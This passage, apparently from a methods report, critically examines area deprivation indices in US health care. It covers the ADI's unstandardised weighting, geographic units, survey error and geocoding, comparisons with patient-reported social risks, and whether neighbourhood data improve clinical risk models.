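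The error is worst in expensive cities. Nearly all of Washington, DC, falls in the three most advantaged tenths of the Atlas ranking. One Medicare payment programme counted neighbourhoods at or above the 85th percentile as deprived, and none of the city's 532 block groups reached that threshold. In the standardised version, 85 did. Where houses are cheap, the Atlas overstates deprivation. In Kansas, 30% of block groups reached the threshold in the Atlas version and 13% in the standardised one. *Balanced Area Deprivation Index (bADI)* (Morid, Tillman and Halperin, 2025) compares two parts of the Bronx in New York. The South Bronx is among the poorest congressional districts in the country and has low life expectancy, while the paper describes the Upper East Bronx as one of the richest, with life expectancy near the top. The Atlas puts both in its least deprived fifths. The score would give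 a nurse no reason to ask a patient from the South Bronx about prescriptions.

The problem is worse where many people rent, because the census calculates median home value from owner-occupied homes only. In the tenth of block groups with the fewest owners, 21% of residents are poor on average, yet the average median home value is about $350,000, well above the national figure. A few expensive houses can therefore determine the rank of a neighbourhood where nearly everyone rents.

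The index's makers, Powell, Sheehy and Kind (2023), defend it in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*. They base their case on the many independent studies that link the ADI to health outcomes, and write that opinion pieces "do not outweigh nearly 1000 peer reviewed scientific articles". Petterson answers that income and home value are also linked to health, as is almost any sensible measure of deprivation, so these studies cannot show that the index measures 17 things rather than two.

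The defence is reasonable to a degree when the index is used as a predictor, because a model fitted to patients' outcomes can learn a useful weight for what is in effect a ranking by home value. It is much weaker when the index is shown as context, because the nurse reads the number as a description of a deprived or comfortable place. Even for prediction, Franchi and colleagues found that the SDI, the SVI and a standardised ADI performed about equally well, and all better than the unstandardised ADI.

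Petterson worked at the Robert Graham Center, which publishes the rival SDI, and Morid and colleagues work for Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth. But the calculation uses public data, and researchers at the University at Albany (*Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed*, 2023) had already reported flaws in the index in New York State.

The fourth version of the Atlas, released in July 2023, uses shrinkage, which pulls unreliable estimates towards steadier ones, but it does not standardise the measures. Its makers expected very little change in the rankings, though Petterson found that about one block group in ten rose by ten points or more and another one in ten fell by ten or more.

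In *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) compared a later release of that version with the ReADI, a corrected index that standardises the measures and recalculates the weights from current data. The two indices differed by 20 points or more in 26% of block groups. The researchers then tested how well each index accounted for life expectancy by tract. In the 78% of tracts where the indices differed by less than 20 points, neither was clearly better. Where they differed by more, the ReADI explained an extra 6 to 7% of the variation. Because the outcome was a tract average, the test shows which index describes places better, but not how much a hospital's predictions for its patients would improve.

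Several other corrected versions exist. *National Neighborhood Data Archive (NaNDA)* (Rollings, Melendez and colleagues, 2024) provides a free standardised ADI for 2015, 2020 and 2022, and *The development of the community deprivation index* (Robst, Cogburn and colleagues, 2024) describes a revised index built for a Medicare payment model. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data Identifies Better Ways to Measure Social Risk* (2026) compared eight area measures and found Singh's own version the most consistent. A data column labelled "ADI" could therefore hold any of several indices. If nearly every block group in Washington, DC scores below 30, the column holds the Atlas version.

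### Block group, tract or ZIP code

Residents of smaller areas are more alike, but linking patients to those areas takes more work and the areas' figures are less reliable. *Evaluating Area-Based Socioeconomic Status Indicators for Monitoring Disparities within Health Care Systems* (Berkowitz, Traore and colleagues, 2014) compared ZIP codes, tracts and block groups for 142,659 adults in a Massachusetts primary care network. Copying the ZIP code from the address field took almost no work and produced a figure for 99% of patients. Finding the tract or block group required geocoding software and left 9 to 11% of patients without a figure. Duke's 97.8% match rate suggests that geocoders have improved since then.

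A drawback of ZIP codes is that their populations are mixed. *Evaluating the Use of Zip Codes as a Proxy for Socioeconomic Status*, a study of joint-replacement patients at one centre, compared the value of each patient's home with the average for the ZIP code. The average was about 18% too high, and 41% of patients were more than one standard deviation away from it. ZIP averages explained 21% of the variation in home values. Since √0.79 is about 0.89, knowing the ZIP code reduces the typical error in estimating the value of one patient's home by only about 11%.

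Researchers disagree about how much the size of the area changes results. Berkowitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which ZIP code data showed weaker links between deprivation and health than tract data did, and occasionally links in the opposite direction. Franchi and colleagues report that in Berkowitz's own data, the three area sizes predicted outcomes about equally well. They recommend the tract and accept the ZIP code as a reasonable substitute. They note that figures for very small areas contain more random error, which shrinks the weight a model gives them and can cancel the benefit of having more similar residents.

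The index also has to suit the area. The Atlas makers advise using the ADI only by block group, and warn that nobody has validated linking it to tracts or ZIP codes. A common shortcut is to average the ranks of the smaller areas. *Association between social vulnerability index and cataract surgery care in medicare beneficiaries* did this with the SVI, giving each ZIP code the average of its tracts' scores, weighted by where its residents live. Suppose half of a ZIP code's residents live in tracts at the 5th percentile and half in tracts at the 95th. The average is 50, although nobody there lives in a tract near the 50th percentile. Ng and colleagues instead added up the underlying counts, such as the number of poor people, and then ranked the larger areas against each other. This gives a correct rank for the ZIP code, but still doesn't show the difference between its tracts.

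Privacy rules often leave analysts with only the first three digits of the ZIP code. The whole country has 886 three-digit areas in Ng and colleagues' data, with an average of several hundred thousand people each.

Some data sets have no home addresses. *Validity of Area-Based Social Risk Indices Used at Higher-Level Geographies* (Hendrix, Gladish and colleagues, 2026) assessed how well the ReADI, SDI and SVI represent patients' risks and outcomes at five sizes of area, using the patient's address and the clinic's. When the clinic's address is used, all its patients get the same score whichever index is used, so the score can help to compare clinics but cannot distinguish between patients within a clinic. A school's address has the same drawback, and *Area Deprivation and Social Vulnerability Are Associated with Pediatric Vision Screening Outcomes* used school addresses to assign the ADI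 and SVI to children.

Boundaries matter as well as size, as Huang's simulated zones showed, and the Census Bureau redraws some tracts every ten years. NAACCR (2021), the North American association of cancer registries, suggests recording the year of diagnosis with each address so that staff can match the address to the census boundaries of that time. If a hospital joins tract codes from one decade to a table from another, some patients will have no match, and others may be given data for an area with different boundaries.

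### Survey error and a tract on the line

Every tract figure from the American Community Survey is an estimate from a sample. CDC/ATSDR publish a margin of error with each SVI measure, and the true value should lie within that margin of the estimate about 90% of the time.

Suppose a tool treats a tract as highly deprived if more than 20% of its residents are poor, one of the cut-offs that Berkowitz and colleagues used. One tract's true poverty rate stays at 18%, and the survey estimate has a 90% margin of error of 6 percentage points. The standard error is that margin divided by 1.645, or about 3.6 points. The cut-off is 2 points above the true rate, or 0.55 standard errors, so if the sampling error is normally distributed, the survey would wrongly classify the tract as highly deprived 29% of the time. Two separate five-year samples would give different classifications 41% of the time (2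 × 0.29 × 0.71).

The discharge model described earlier gave a heart failure patient a 22% risk of readmission if he lived in a highly deprived area and 16% if he did not. If that model used this cut-off, a data update could raise the predicted risk for a resident of the tract from 16% to 22% even though nothing had changed for him or his neighbours.

A block group with a quarter of the tract's people has about a quarter of the sample, which roughly doubles the margin of error. With a margin of 12 points, the same block group would be on the wrong side of the cutoff 39% of the time. An index built from 16 measures is steadier than a single rate because some of the errors cancel. The Atlas ADI benefits little from this because only two measures affect it much. Home values are also least certain where few people own homes. Petterson found that the margin of error on the median home value averaged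 about $105,000 in the tenth of block groups with the fewest homeowners.

If the tool uses the percentage itself instead of a cut-off, a small error in the percentage changes the prediction only slightly. If the tool needs a cut-off, its makers can use the published margins of error to mark the tracts that could fall on either side.

An index can also lag behind the five-year census figures it is based on. The most recent SDI on the Graham Center's site uses answers from 2018 to 2022, two years behind the current census figures, so a neighbourhood that has gentrified or lost its main employer since then will have an outdated score.

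### When the address leads to the wrong place

A geocoder can return a specific block group for an address it has located only roughly. The codes in Pitney Bowes' *ZIP + 4 Centroid Location Codes*, part of the manual for a commercial geocoder, show whether a match is accurate to the block group, to the tract or perhaps only to the county, and whether the point on the map is just the post office that delivers the mail. A hospital that stores the block group without the code cannot later tell good matches from bad ones.

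Post office boxes regularly cause this problem. If the man with heart failure collects his mail in town but lives 15 miles out, the software may attach the town's figures to him. CDC/ATSDR note that some ZIP codes used for boxes, businesses or military bases have no matching census ZIP area, so patients with these codes may get no score. SVI files record missing values as −999. If a program imports that as a number, the patient appears to live in the least vulnerable place in the country.

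When an address fails to match, some teams assign the patient to a likely tract. *Population Estimates and Hypertension and Diabetes Prevalence* used a federal table that lists how each ZIP code's residents are divided among tracts. If a ZIP code has 50% of its people in one tract, 30% in another and 20% in a third, and software assigns tracts at random in those proportions, it will choose the right one 38% of the time. These errors have little effect on counts of patients by area, but they make the assigned tract a poor basis for conclusions about an individual patient.

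When patients move, an old address links them to the wrong neighbourhood, but replacing it with the new one can create a different error in a model's training data. If illness forces some patients into cheaper areas, a model trained on their current addresses will associate those areas with admissions that happened before the move. The training data should hold each patient's address at the time of each admission.

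A patient's changes of address may be more useful than the neighbourhood score. *Social Risks and Health Care Use in Medically Complex Patients*, a study at the insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente, treated two or more moves within a year as a sign of unstable housing, and a move from a better-resourced area to a poorer one as a sign of worsening finances. Both are facts about the patient, and they are lost when a record system overwrites old addresses.

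A patient without a home may give the address of a shelter, a relative or the hospital itself, and the software will score whichever address it receives. It is safer to leave the area field blank and record that the patient has no home, which gives a care manager far more information than any percentile. It is unclear how much bias bad addresses cause overall. *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data* lists it as unknown for its network of clinics.

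### The order of the choices

The index should be chosen late, although vendors tend to present it first. Whether an index is suitable at all depends on what the figure is for. For example, distance to a pharmacy is a better measure of access to one than an index is. The quality of the addresses then limits how small the area can be, and the size of the area limits the choice of index.

| Choice, in order | Sign that it has gone wrong |
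|---|---|
| What the figure is for | Staff cannot name anything they would do differently for a patient with a high score. |
| Which address, and how good a match to require | Dozens of unrelated patients have the same map coordinates, often those of a post office, a shelter or the hospital. |
| Size of area | The link with the outcome disappears or reverses when an analyst repeats the work one size up or down. |
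| Index and version | Neighbourhoods that local clinicians know to be very different get similar scores. |
| National or state ranking, and any cut-off | Almost all of the hospital's patients are above the line, or almost none, or patients who have not moved cross it at each update. |

A sign listed in a lower row of the table can have its cause in a higher row. For example, if patients who have not moved cross the cutoff after an update, the hospital should check whether it changed its geocoder that year before attributing the change to the survey.

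## Checking the neighbourhood figure against what patients report

Once a hospital has chosen an index, an area size and a way of matching addresses, it can check how well the neighbourhood figure describes its own patients by asking some of them about their social risks. Social risks are a patient's own adverse circumstances, such as running short of food, unstable housing or trouble paying bills. Most tools turn the index into a flag, for example for every patient whose tract is among the most deprived quarter in the country, so the results fit in a four-cell table of whether patients were flagged and whether they reported a social risk.

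### The two-by-two table

In *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data*, Cottrell and colleagues studied 36,578 patients (one is missing from their table) at community health centres, which mostly treat people with public insurance or none. The clinics asked these patients about food, housing or financial strain between 2016 and 2018. The researchers counted a patient as at risk if any answer was positive, and flagged every tract at or above the 75th national percentile of the Social Deprivation Index.

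| | Flagged tract | Other tract | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one social risk | 6,516 | 4,342 | 10,858 |
| No social risk | 14,681 | 11,038 | 25,719 |
| All | 21,197 | 15,380 | 36,577 |

Sensitivity is the share of at-risk patients who are flagged, here 6,516 ÷ 10,858, or 60.0%. Specificity is the share of patients without a risk who are not flagged, 11,038 ÷ 25,719, or 42.9%, so the other 57.1% lived in flagged tracts. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are at risk, 6,516 ÷ 21,197, or 30.7%.

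The index's sensitivity of 60% is little better than chance, because it flagged 58.0% of all patients. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 58.0% of those at risk, or 224 fewer of the 10,858 at-risk patients. Among all patients, 29.7% were at risk, and the positive predictive value was 30.7%. Learning that a patient lives in a flagged tract should therefore raise a nurse's estimate of the chance of a social risk by only one percentage point.

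The flag classified 48.0% of patients correctly, while a rule that labelled nobody at risk would have been right for 70.3%. The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives 48% as the share misclassified, which was 52%. Among at-risk patients, 40.0% lived outside the flagged tracts. The abstract mistakenly gives this figure as 42%, which is the share of the whole sample living there.

Some of the weak agreement may come from how the clinics screened patients. They chose whom to ask, and the sample was under 1% of the network's patients. Only 39% of the sample had an answer on record about financial strain, and half of those patients reported it. The "no social risk" row must therefore include people in financial trouble whom nobody had asked about money.

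The clinics also asked 2,561 of the at-risk patients whether they wanted help, and 35.5% said yes. The share living in flagged tracts was 63.3% both among those who wanted help and among those who did not, so the flag did not help predict which patients with a known social risk would accept an offer.

### Running the check on a hospital's own patients

The sample should come from the patients to whom the tool will apply, in both flagged and unflagged areas. Answers already in the record are a poor substitute because staff don't ask patients at random. Bensken and colleagues found that, of 1.33 million adults who visited the same network of health centres in 2021, clinics had asked only 18% about social risks. Men, uninsured patients and people at or below the poverty line were less likely than others to have been asked, and more likely to report a risk when they were. *Structured and unstructured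 social risk factor documentation in the electronic health record* (Iott, Rivas and colleagues, 2024) found that both the coded fields and the free-text notes understate the risks that patients report themselves. It is safer to draw names at random, try to reach everyone on the list, and count those who refuse.

Sensitivity is measured only on at-risk patients, so a hospital has to question many others to find enough of them. To estimate a sensitivity near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)², or about 384 at-risk patients. If 30% of its patients are at risk, it must question about 1,280. Vest, Harle and Blackburn (2025), in *Performance of 2-Stage Health-Related Social Needs Screening Using Area-Level Measures*, cite estimates of $5 to $8 per patient when staff ask the questions, so the check would cost roughly $6,400 to $10,200.

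If few patients live in flagged areas, the hospital may want to sample those areas more heavily, but it must then correct for this when calculating sensitivity. Suppose 20% of its patients live in flagged areas. Staff question 500 patients from flagged areas and find 200 at risk, then question 500 from other areas and find 100 at risk. Dividing 200 by 300 gives a sensitivity of 67%, which is too high because half the sample, but only a fifth of the hospital's patients, comes from flagged areas. The at-risk rates are 40% in flagged areas and 20% elsewhere, so out of every 100 patients at the hospital, 8 are at risk in flagged areas and 16 elsewhere. The correct sensitivity is 8 ÷ 24, or 33%.

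Staff should ask everyone the same questions, in the patient's language, before seeing the area flag. It also helps to give patients a longer, established questionnaire for each risk alongside the clinic's usual short questions, as Vest, Harle and Blackburn did. When the area flag and the short questions disagree, the longer answers show which is more often right. The neighbourhood figure may already be in the patient's record. According to *Validation of the Jefferson health-related social needs screener*, the widely used record software Epic calculates a Social Vulnerability Index for each patient from the address on file.

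The analyst then builds a table for each combination of risk and cut-off the hospital might use, comparing sensitivity with the share of patients flagged, and positive predictive value with the share of all patients who are at risk. The analyst also breaks down the at-risk patients the flag missed by age, language, race and clinic to see whether they come mainly from one group.

### What later studies found

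Other researchers have repeated the comparison in quite different populations. Brown, Franklin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing area-level deprivation as a proxy for individual-level social risks*, used a survey of 77,503 Medicare Advantage members that the insurer Humana ran in 2019 and 2020. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people on Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for those over 65. Flagging the worst quarter on each of three area-level indices missed most members at risk. Sensitivity was at most 42% for every index and risk, and specificity ranged from 62% to 87%.

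Knox, Tucher and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk at Individual vs Neighborhood Levels and Health Care Use*, studied 13,527 people who joined a Kaiser Permanente plan in Northern California through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Of the 4,936 who reported a social risk, 2,305 lived in the most deprived quarter of neighbourhoods, so the neighbourhood measure had a sensitivity of 46.7%.

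Telzak, Levano and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding individual health-related social needs in the context of area-level social determinants*, analysed 45,279 patients (the abstract gives 45,312) in a single health system in the Bronx. They report a positive predictive value of about 78% for the Social Deprivation Index and the Social Vulnerability Index, far above any in the other studies. That figure is the share of flagged tracts that were "high need", meaning that at least 19.3% of a tract's screened patients reported a need. Among patients in the most deprived third of tracts on the Social Deprivation Index, 23.2% reported a need. Someone who read the 78% as a patient's chance of being in need would overstate that chance more than threefold and commit the ecological fallacy the study was meant to warn against. The paper's discussion makes this mistake easier by comparing its share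 of missed tracts, 47%, with the 40% of patients missed in the health centres.

In the Bronx, the rates of need in the least, middle and most deprived thirds were 12.4%, 19.8% and 23.2%. Their average equals the overall rate of 18.5%, which suggests that each third held about the same number of patients. If so, the most deprived third contained about 42% of the patients with a need (23.2 ÷ (12.4 + 19.8 + 23.2)).

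| Patients | Flagged | Sensitivity | At risk among flagged | At risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health centres, 13 states | 58.0% | 60.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Medicaid, Northern California | 42.5% | 46.7% | 40.1% | 36.5% |
| Medicare Advantage, national | 25% | 32% | 58% | 46% |
| One health system, Bronx | about 33% | about 42% | 23.2% | 18.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Medicaid study used the Neighborhood Deprivation Index, while the others used the Social Deprivation Index. The health centre and Medicare Advantage rows cover the same three risks (food, housing and financial strain), but the Medicaid study added transport and the Bronx questionnaire covered ten kinds of need. Even so, in every row the flag identified at-risk patients better than random selection would, though it never raised the chance that a patient was at risk by more than 12 percentage points.

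Two further studies report an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a social risk lives in a more deprived area than a randomly chosen patient without one. Bensken and colleagues set cut-offs for three indices on 70% of their 244,155 screened patients and tested them on the rest. The AUCs were 0.47 to 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Accuracy was 63% to 68%, but predicting no risk for every patient would have been right 75% of the time, because only 25.2% had a risk.

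In *Neighborhood- and Patient-Level Socioecological Determinants of Health Assessed Before Major Surgery*, Schultz, Linhares and colleagues (2025) used an 88-item survey to interview 234 patients within two weeks before their operations. The AUC for predicting a high survey score was 0.667 with the Social Vulnerability Index and 0.626 with the Area Deprivation Index. The sample was small and 92% white, and the 95% confidence interval for the Social Vulnerability Index's AUC was 0.588 to 0.746. Even at 0.746, the index would rank a patient without a high score above a patient with one about a quarter of the time.

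### Why the results differ

Much of the difference in sensitivity and specificity comes from the cut-off. In the Bronx data, flagging the most deprived third of patients gives a sensitivity of about 42% and a specificity of about 69%. Flagging the upper two-thirds would raise sensitivity to 78% and lower specificity to 36%. Sensitivity and specificity were 60% and 43% in the health centre study, but 32% and 81% in the Medicare Advantage study, largely because the same national cut-off flagged 58% of patients in the first and 25% in the second. A vendor can therefore report almost any sensitivity by changing the cut-off, so the figure is hard to interpret without the share of patients flagged.

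The mix of patients matters more to whether the index is useful. Health centres draw people with little money from every kind of neighbourhood, so their patients from better-off tracts are often poor themselves. In the health centre data, 28.7% of patients from the second least deprived quarter of tracts reported a risk, compared with 30.7% in the most deprived quarter. Everyone in the Medicaid study had a low income by definition. Medicare Advantage members range from poor to well off, and among them the flag raised the chance of a risk from 46% to 58%. Brown and colleagues also point to differences in age and race between their sample and the health centres'. A general hospital with a broad mix of patients should probably expect results closer to Brown and colleagues' than to the health centres'.

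Some risks also follow neighbourhoods more closely than others. Among the Medicaid enrollees, transport problems were about 40% more common in the most deprived areas than elsewhere (14.9% against 10.7%), but housing problems were only about 16% more common (16.7% against 14.4%). *Insult to Injury*, a study of people awaiting cancer surgery, linked neighbourhood deprivation to food insecurity and limited health literacy, but not to most of the other needs it covered. In *Self-reported social determinants of health and area-level social vulnerability* (Brignone, LeJeune and colleagues, 2024), the odds of a positive answer were between 1.74 and 3.73 times as high in the most vulnerable fifth of areas as in the least vulnerable fifth.

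Odds ratios of that size can mislead a buyer, because only about one in four patients in the most vulnerable areas reported a need. If 8% of patients in the least vulnerable areas have a need, odds 3.73 times as high correspond to 24% in the most vulnerable areas, which is three times the rate.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the risk is, whichever index is used. In the Medicare Advantage study it ranged from 8% to 70%, largely because 8% of members reported unstable housing and 55% reported at least one of six risks. Flagging members at random would have given a value of about 55% for at least one risk, so the index added only about 15 percentage points.

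The choice of index made little difference in most of the studies, but the Bronx study was an exception. There, 16.0% of patients in the most deprived third on the Area Deprivation Index reported a need, compared with 17.6% in the least deprived third. Telzak and colleagues used ranks that run up to ten, which suggests they used the Neighborhood Atlas version of the index. That version's dependence on home values would explain such a result in New York.

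Differences in how clinics ask patients about their needs can completely hide the link between neighbourhood and need. Bensken and colleagues pooled data from 113 health systems, which used different questions at different points in a visit. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the health system accounted for 38% of the remaining variation in who reported a risk. If a clinic in a poor area asks casually at the front desk and one in a better-off area asks carefully in private, the pooled data will show little link between area and need even if a strong one exists. The study's AUCs just below 0.5 are therefore weak evidence about how an index would perform in one hospital with one questionnaire, which is a good reason to run a local check.

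### Asking only the patients from poor ZIP codes

As a compromise, some organisations propose using patients' addresses to decide who gets the questionnaire. Vest, Harle and Blackburn tested this two-stage screening on 1,351 adult primary care patients in Indianapolis and Gainesville, Florida. The first stage selected patients living in ZIP codes among the poorest quarter in their state, and the second used the short questions in Epic. All the patients answered both the short questions and the longer questionnaires, whatever their address, so the researchers could see whom each stage would have missed.

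The two stages together found 65% of the patients with food insecurity but only 18% of those with financial strain, with unstable housing, transport barriers and legal problems in between. Specificity was above 93% for every need, and most of the patients flagged at both stages had the need, but this was because of the questions, since the ZIP code alone had a specificity of 41% to 45%.

Two-stage screening cannot find patients in need whom the first stage screens out. Epic's food questions alone caught 95% of food-insecure patients. If they worked equally well in rich and poor ZIP codes, a figure of 65% for the two stages combined means that about 68% of food-insecure patients lived in the poor ones, compared with 60% of the whole sample. The other 32% would never have seen the questions.

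The patients whom screening by ZIP code missed were younger on average and had less schooling than those it correctly left unflagged. For food and housing, a larger share of the missed patients were Black, Hispanic or from other minority groups. Replacing ZIP code poverty with the Area Deprivation Index by block group, a smaller area, gave similar results.

Questioning only patients from poor ZIP codes saves little money for the number of food-insecure patients it misses. Among 1,000 patients like these, about 400 would be food-insecure. Questioning everyone costs $5,000 to $8,000 and finds 380 of them, while questioning only the 600 in poor ZIP codes costs $3,000 to $4,800 and finds 260. The hospital saves $2,000 to $3,200 but misses 120 more people, a saving of roughly $17 to $27 for each additional person missed. The paper's discussion puts the reduction in questionnaires at more than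 half, but 60% of its patients lived in the poor ZIP codes, so the reduction would have been 40%.

Still, if a clinic can question only 600 of the 1,000 patients, choosing them at random would find about 228 who are food-insecure, 32 fewer than choosing by ZIP code. Choosing by ZIP code is therefore slightly better, but it leaves out the same people every year.

A first stage can also be a single question. In *The Relationship Between Health-Related Social Needs and Screening Mammography Among Women*, a network of health centres asked 3,711 people one general question. Only 3% gave no answer, and 32% reported a need. Of those who reported a need, 74% completed a longer form, and 82% of the completed forms listed at least one specific need. The network did not give the long form to people who answered no, so nobody knows how many needs the single question missed. But the question gets an answer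 from the patient, and asking it first cut the number of long forms by about two-thirds.

### What questionnaires miss

Defenders of area data can fairly object that these studies treat patients' answers as the truth. Vest, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs*, compared Epic's short questions with longer published questionnaires in 1,252 adults in Indianapolis. The short questions detected 96% of cases of food insecurity, 62% of housing instability, 55% of transport barriers and 27% of financial strain. They missed every need except legal problems more often in people over 66 than in younger people. For food, housing, transport and financial needs, about nine in ten "yes" answers were correct.

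These errors make area data look worse than they are, and the size of the effect can be calculated. If a share p of the patients in an area have a need, the share who report it is

(1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity and specificity are those of the questionnaire. The first term is the same in flagged and unflagged areas, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The reported gap between the two kinds of area is therefore the true gap multiplied by the bracket. For the food questions the bracket is 0.96 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.88, and for housing it is 0.55. For financial strain it is 0.25, so a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 5.

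In the health centre study, 30.7% of patients in flagged tracts and 28.2% elsewhere reported a risk, a gap of 2.5 points. If the clinics' questions performed like the housing questions, the true gap would be about 4.5 points, still far too small to identify which patients are at risk from their addresses. This estimate assumes that the questionnaire is equally accurate in flagged tracts and elsewhere. If patients in flagged tracts are more likely to hide their risks, the true gap is wider.

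Many people also never answer questions about their social needs. Humana's survey yielded complete data for 20% of the members it reached. Kaiser Permanente's national survey, used in *Social Risk and Acute Health Care Utilization Among Insured Adults*, had a response rate of 23.3%, and its Medicaid questionnaire reached an estimated half of new enrollees. Knox and colleagues cite research in which fewer than half of the patients surveyed in a large health system agreed that it should ask about social needs, and people with social risks were less comfortable with the questions than people without them. By contrast, nearly everyone has an address on file. In *Performance of 2-Stage Health-Related Social Needs Screening*, the researchers could assign a ZIP code poverty rate to 99.7% of patients.

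*Area-Level Indices and Health Care Use*, a study of children with brain and nervous system tumours, concludes that area-level indices may not help staff decide which families need social services. It also lists low response rates, half-finished forms and staff time as drawbacks of asking families directly. Letting patients fill in the form themselves, on a tablet or through the hospital's website, lowers the cost per patient but can exclude people who read poorly or have no internet access.

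Software that infers needs from the medical record does not yet solve this problem. Vest and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on a year of each patient's records plus the deprivation index and median income for the patient's address. Depending on the need, the model identified 62% to 79% of the patients who had it, more than the questionnaire did for transport and financial strain. But 38% to 71% of the patients it flagged did not have the need. A search of the clinical notes for phrases about each need found at most 13% of cases.

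### What weak agreement rules out

The comparisons are strong enough to rule out letting the software or a care manager record a neighbourhood's deprivation as the patient's own. In the health centres, 69% of the people labelled this way would have reported no social risk. The comparisons also rule out skipping the questions because a neighbourhood's score is low. Flaws in the questionnaires don't justify either practice, because they are a reason to ask better questions and give no evidence that an address is a more accurate guide to a patient's social risk.

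The tract counts from the Bronx are the right figures for planning for a whole population, such as when a health system is deciding where to open a food pantry. Brown and colleagues argue that area data may capture a community's needs better than screening does, since patients who attend regularly and agree to answer are not typical of their neighbours. About 78% of the tracts flagged by the Social Deprivation Index or the Social Vulnerability Index had above-average need among the patients screened there, but the indices missed nearly half of the high-need tracts, so a planner would want the screening results as well.

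Neighbourhood data also remains useful as context after patients report their own circumstances, because using it this way assumes nothing about a patient's finances, and a questionnaire about food or rent won't show that a tract has no pharmacy.

The neighbourhood figure may help to predict illness even if it agrees only weakly with what patients report. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2.8 million patients in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, the full study behind the Census Bureau's comparison of eight indices. The Area Deprivation Index performed best of the eight, and it predicted health and death more consistently across subgroups than measures of individuals' own social circumstances did. An index can be a poor guide to who is short of food and still reflect something else that makes people ill.

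In the Medicaid study, the neighbourhood index and patients' own answers agreed for emergency department visits but not for mental health care. When Knox and colleagues put both measures into one model, living in a deprived area was associated with 26% more emergency department visits over the previous year, and reporting a social risk with 28% more. Patients who reported a risk had 33% more mental health visits, while patients in deprived areas had 15% fewer, perhaps because care is harder to get there. A model that used the address in place of the patient's answer would have lowered its forecast of mental health visits for people who in fact had more.

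## Testing whether neighbourhood data improve a risk prediction

A deprivation index can be closely linked to diabetes without improving the predictions of a model that already includes each patient's diagnoses. A buyer therefore needs evidence on whether an area figure makes predictions more accurate, as well as on whether it is associated with the outcome.

### Links between areas and illness

Limburg and colleagues tested association on a very large scale. They linked records from a national registry of primary care practices to the same patients' answers to the American Community Survey, so they could compare eight area measures with each patient's own education, household poverty and occupation. They fitted a separate model for each pairing of a social measure with one of four outcomes. For the area measures, they compared the most deprived fifth with the least deprived.

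After adjustment for age, gender, race, ethnicity and rurality, the area measures were generally more strongly associated with hypertension, diabetes and chronic kidney disease than patients' own circumstances were. Patients' own education and poverty were more strongly associated with death than any area measure was. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data* reports that patients in the most deprived areas were in some cases more than twice as likely to have one of the conditions as those in the least deprived areas.

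Timing may partly explain why personal circumstances predicted chronic disease less well. The health records covered 2019 to 2021, but the survey answers came from any year between 2005 and 2022, so a patient's recorded income could be more than ten years old.

When Limburg and colleagues write that these measures "predict" health, they mean that the two are associated. They describe their task as distinct from developing clinical prediction models, and their models did not include patients' test results, earlier admissions or other diagnoses.

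Neighbourhood deprivation can be strongly associated with a disease and still be a poor way to tell which patients have it. Suppose 10% of people in the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods have diabetes, and the rate rises evenly to 20% in the most deprived fifth. Ranking people by deprivation fifth alone would give an AUC of 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

A personal trait can also be strongly associated with an outcome without clearly improving its prediction. Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, followed 1,998 adults in Baltimore who had no heart disease at the start. Unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at 3.39 times the rate of employed people with the same score on PREVENT, a heart risk calculator. Adding employment status to the score improved its ranking of patients only slightly,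 and the improvement could have been due to chance. Only 55 people died of cardiovascular disease within ten years, so a modest real gain would have been hard to detect.

### Adding area figures to clinical models

The largest test of added accuracy comes from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. In *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models*, Schuler, O’Súilleabháin and colleagues (2020) used data on 2,951,588 adults. Their basic model had 123 variables from administrative records, including age, sex, 117 groups of diagnoses and a score that forecasts cost. They then added 27 variables describing the patient's census tract. These covered deprivation, transport, housing, jobs, food, crime, walkability, and pollution and other environmental factors. The models predicted seven outcomes over the following year, including death, high cost and emergency department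 visits. They trained the models on half the patients and tested them on the other half.

The neighbourhood variables improved none of the seven predictions with any of three machine-learning methods. With the best method, the AUC stayed the same to two decimal places for six outcomes and fell from 0.85 to 0.84 for cost.

Two smaller studies had similar results. Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, added county data to the records of 42,665 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They repeated the readmission test on patients from more than 35 hospitals in All of Us, a national research programme. Mittal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery*, added the Social Vulnerability Index scores of each patient's tract to 88 clinical variables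 for 1,015 neck surgery patients.

| Patients and outcome | AUC, clinical data only | AUC, with area data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser members, high cost | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Kaiser members, death | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Kaiser members, emergency department visits | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Boston intensive care, readmission within 30 days | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All of Us, readmission within 30 days | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neck surgery, readmission within 90 days | 0.646 | 0.635 |

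The intensive care and All of Us rows are for models that used only structured clinical data. Adding the Boston hospital's discharge notes did not change the conclusion.

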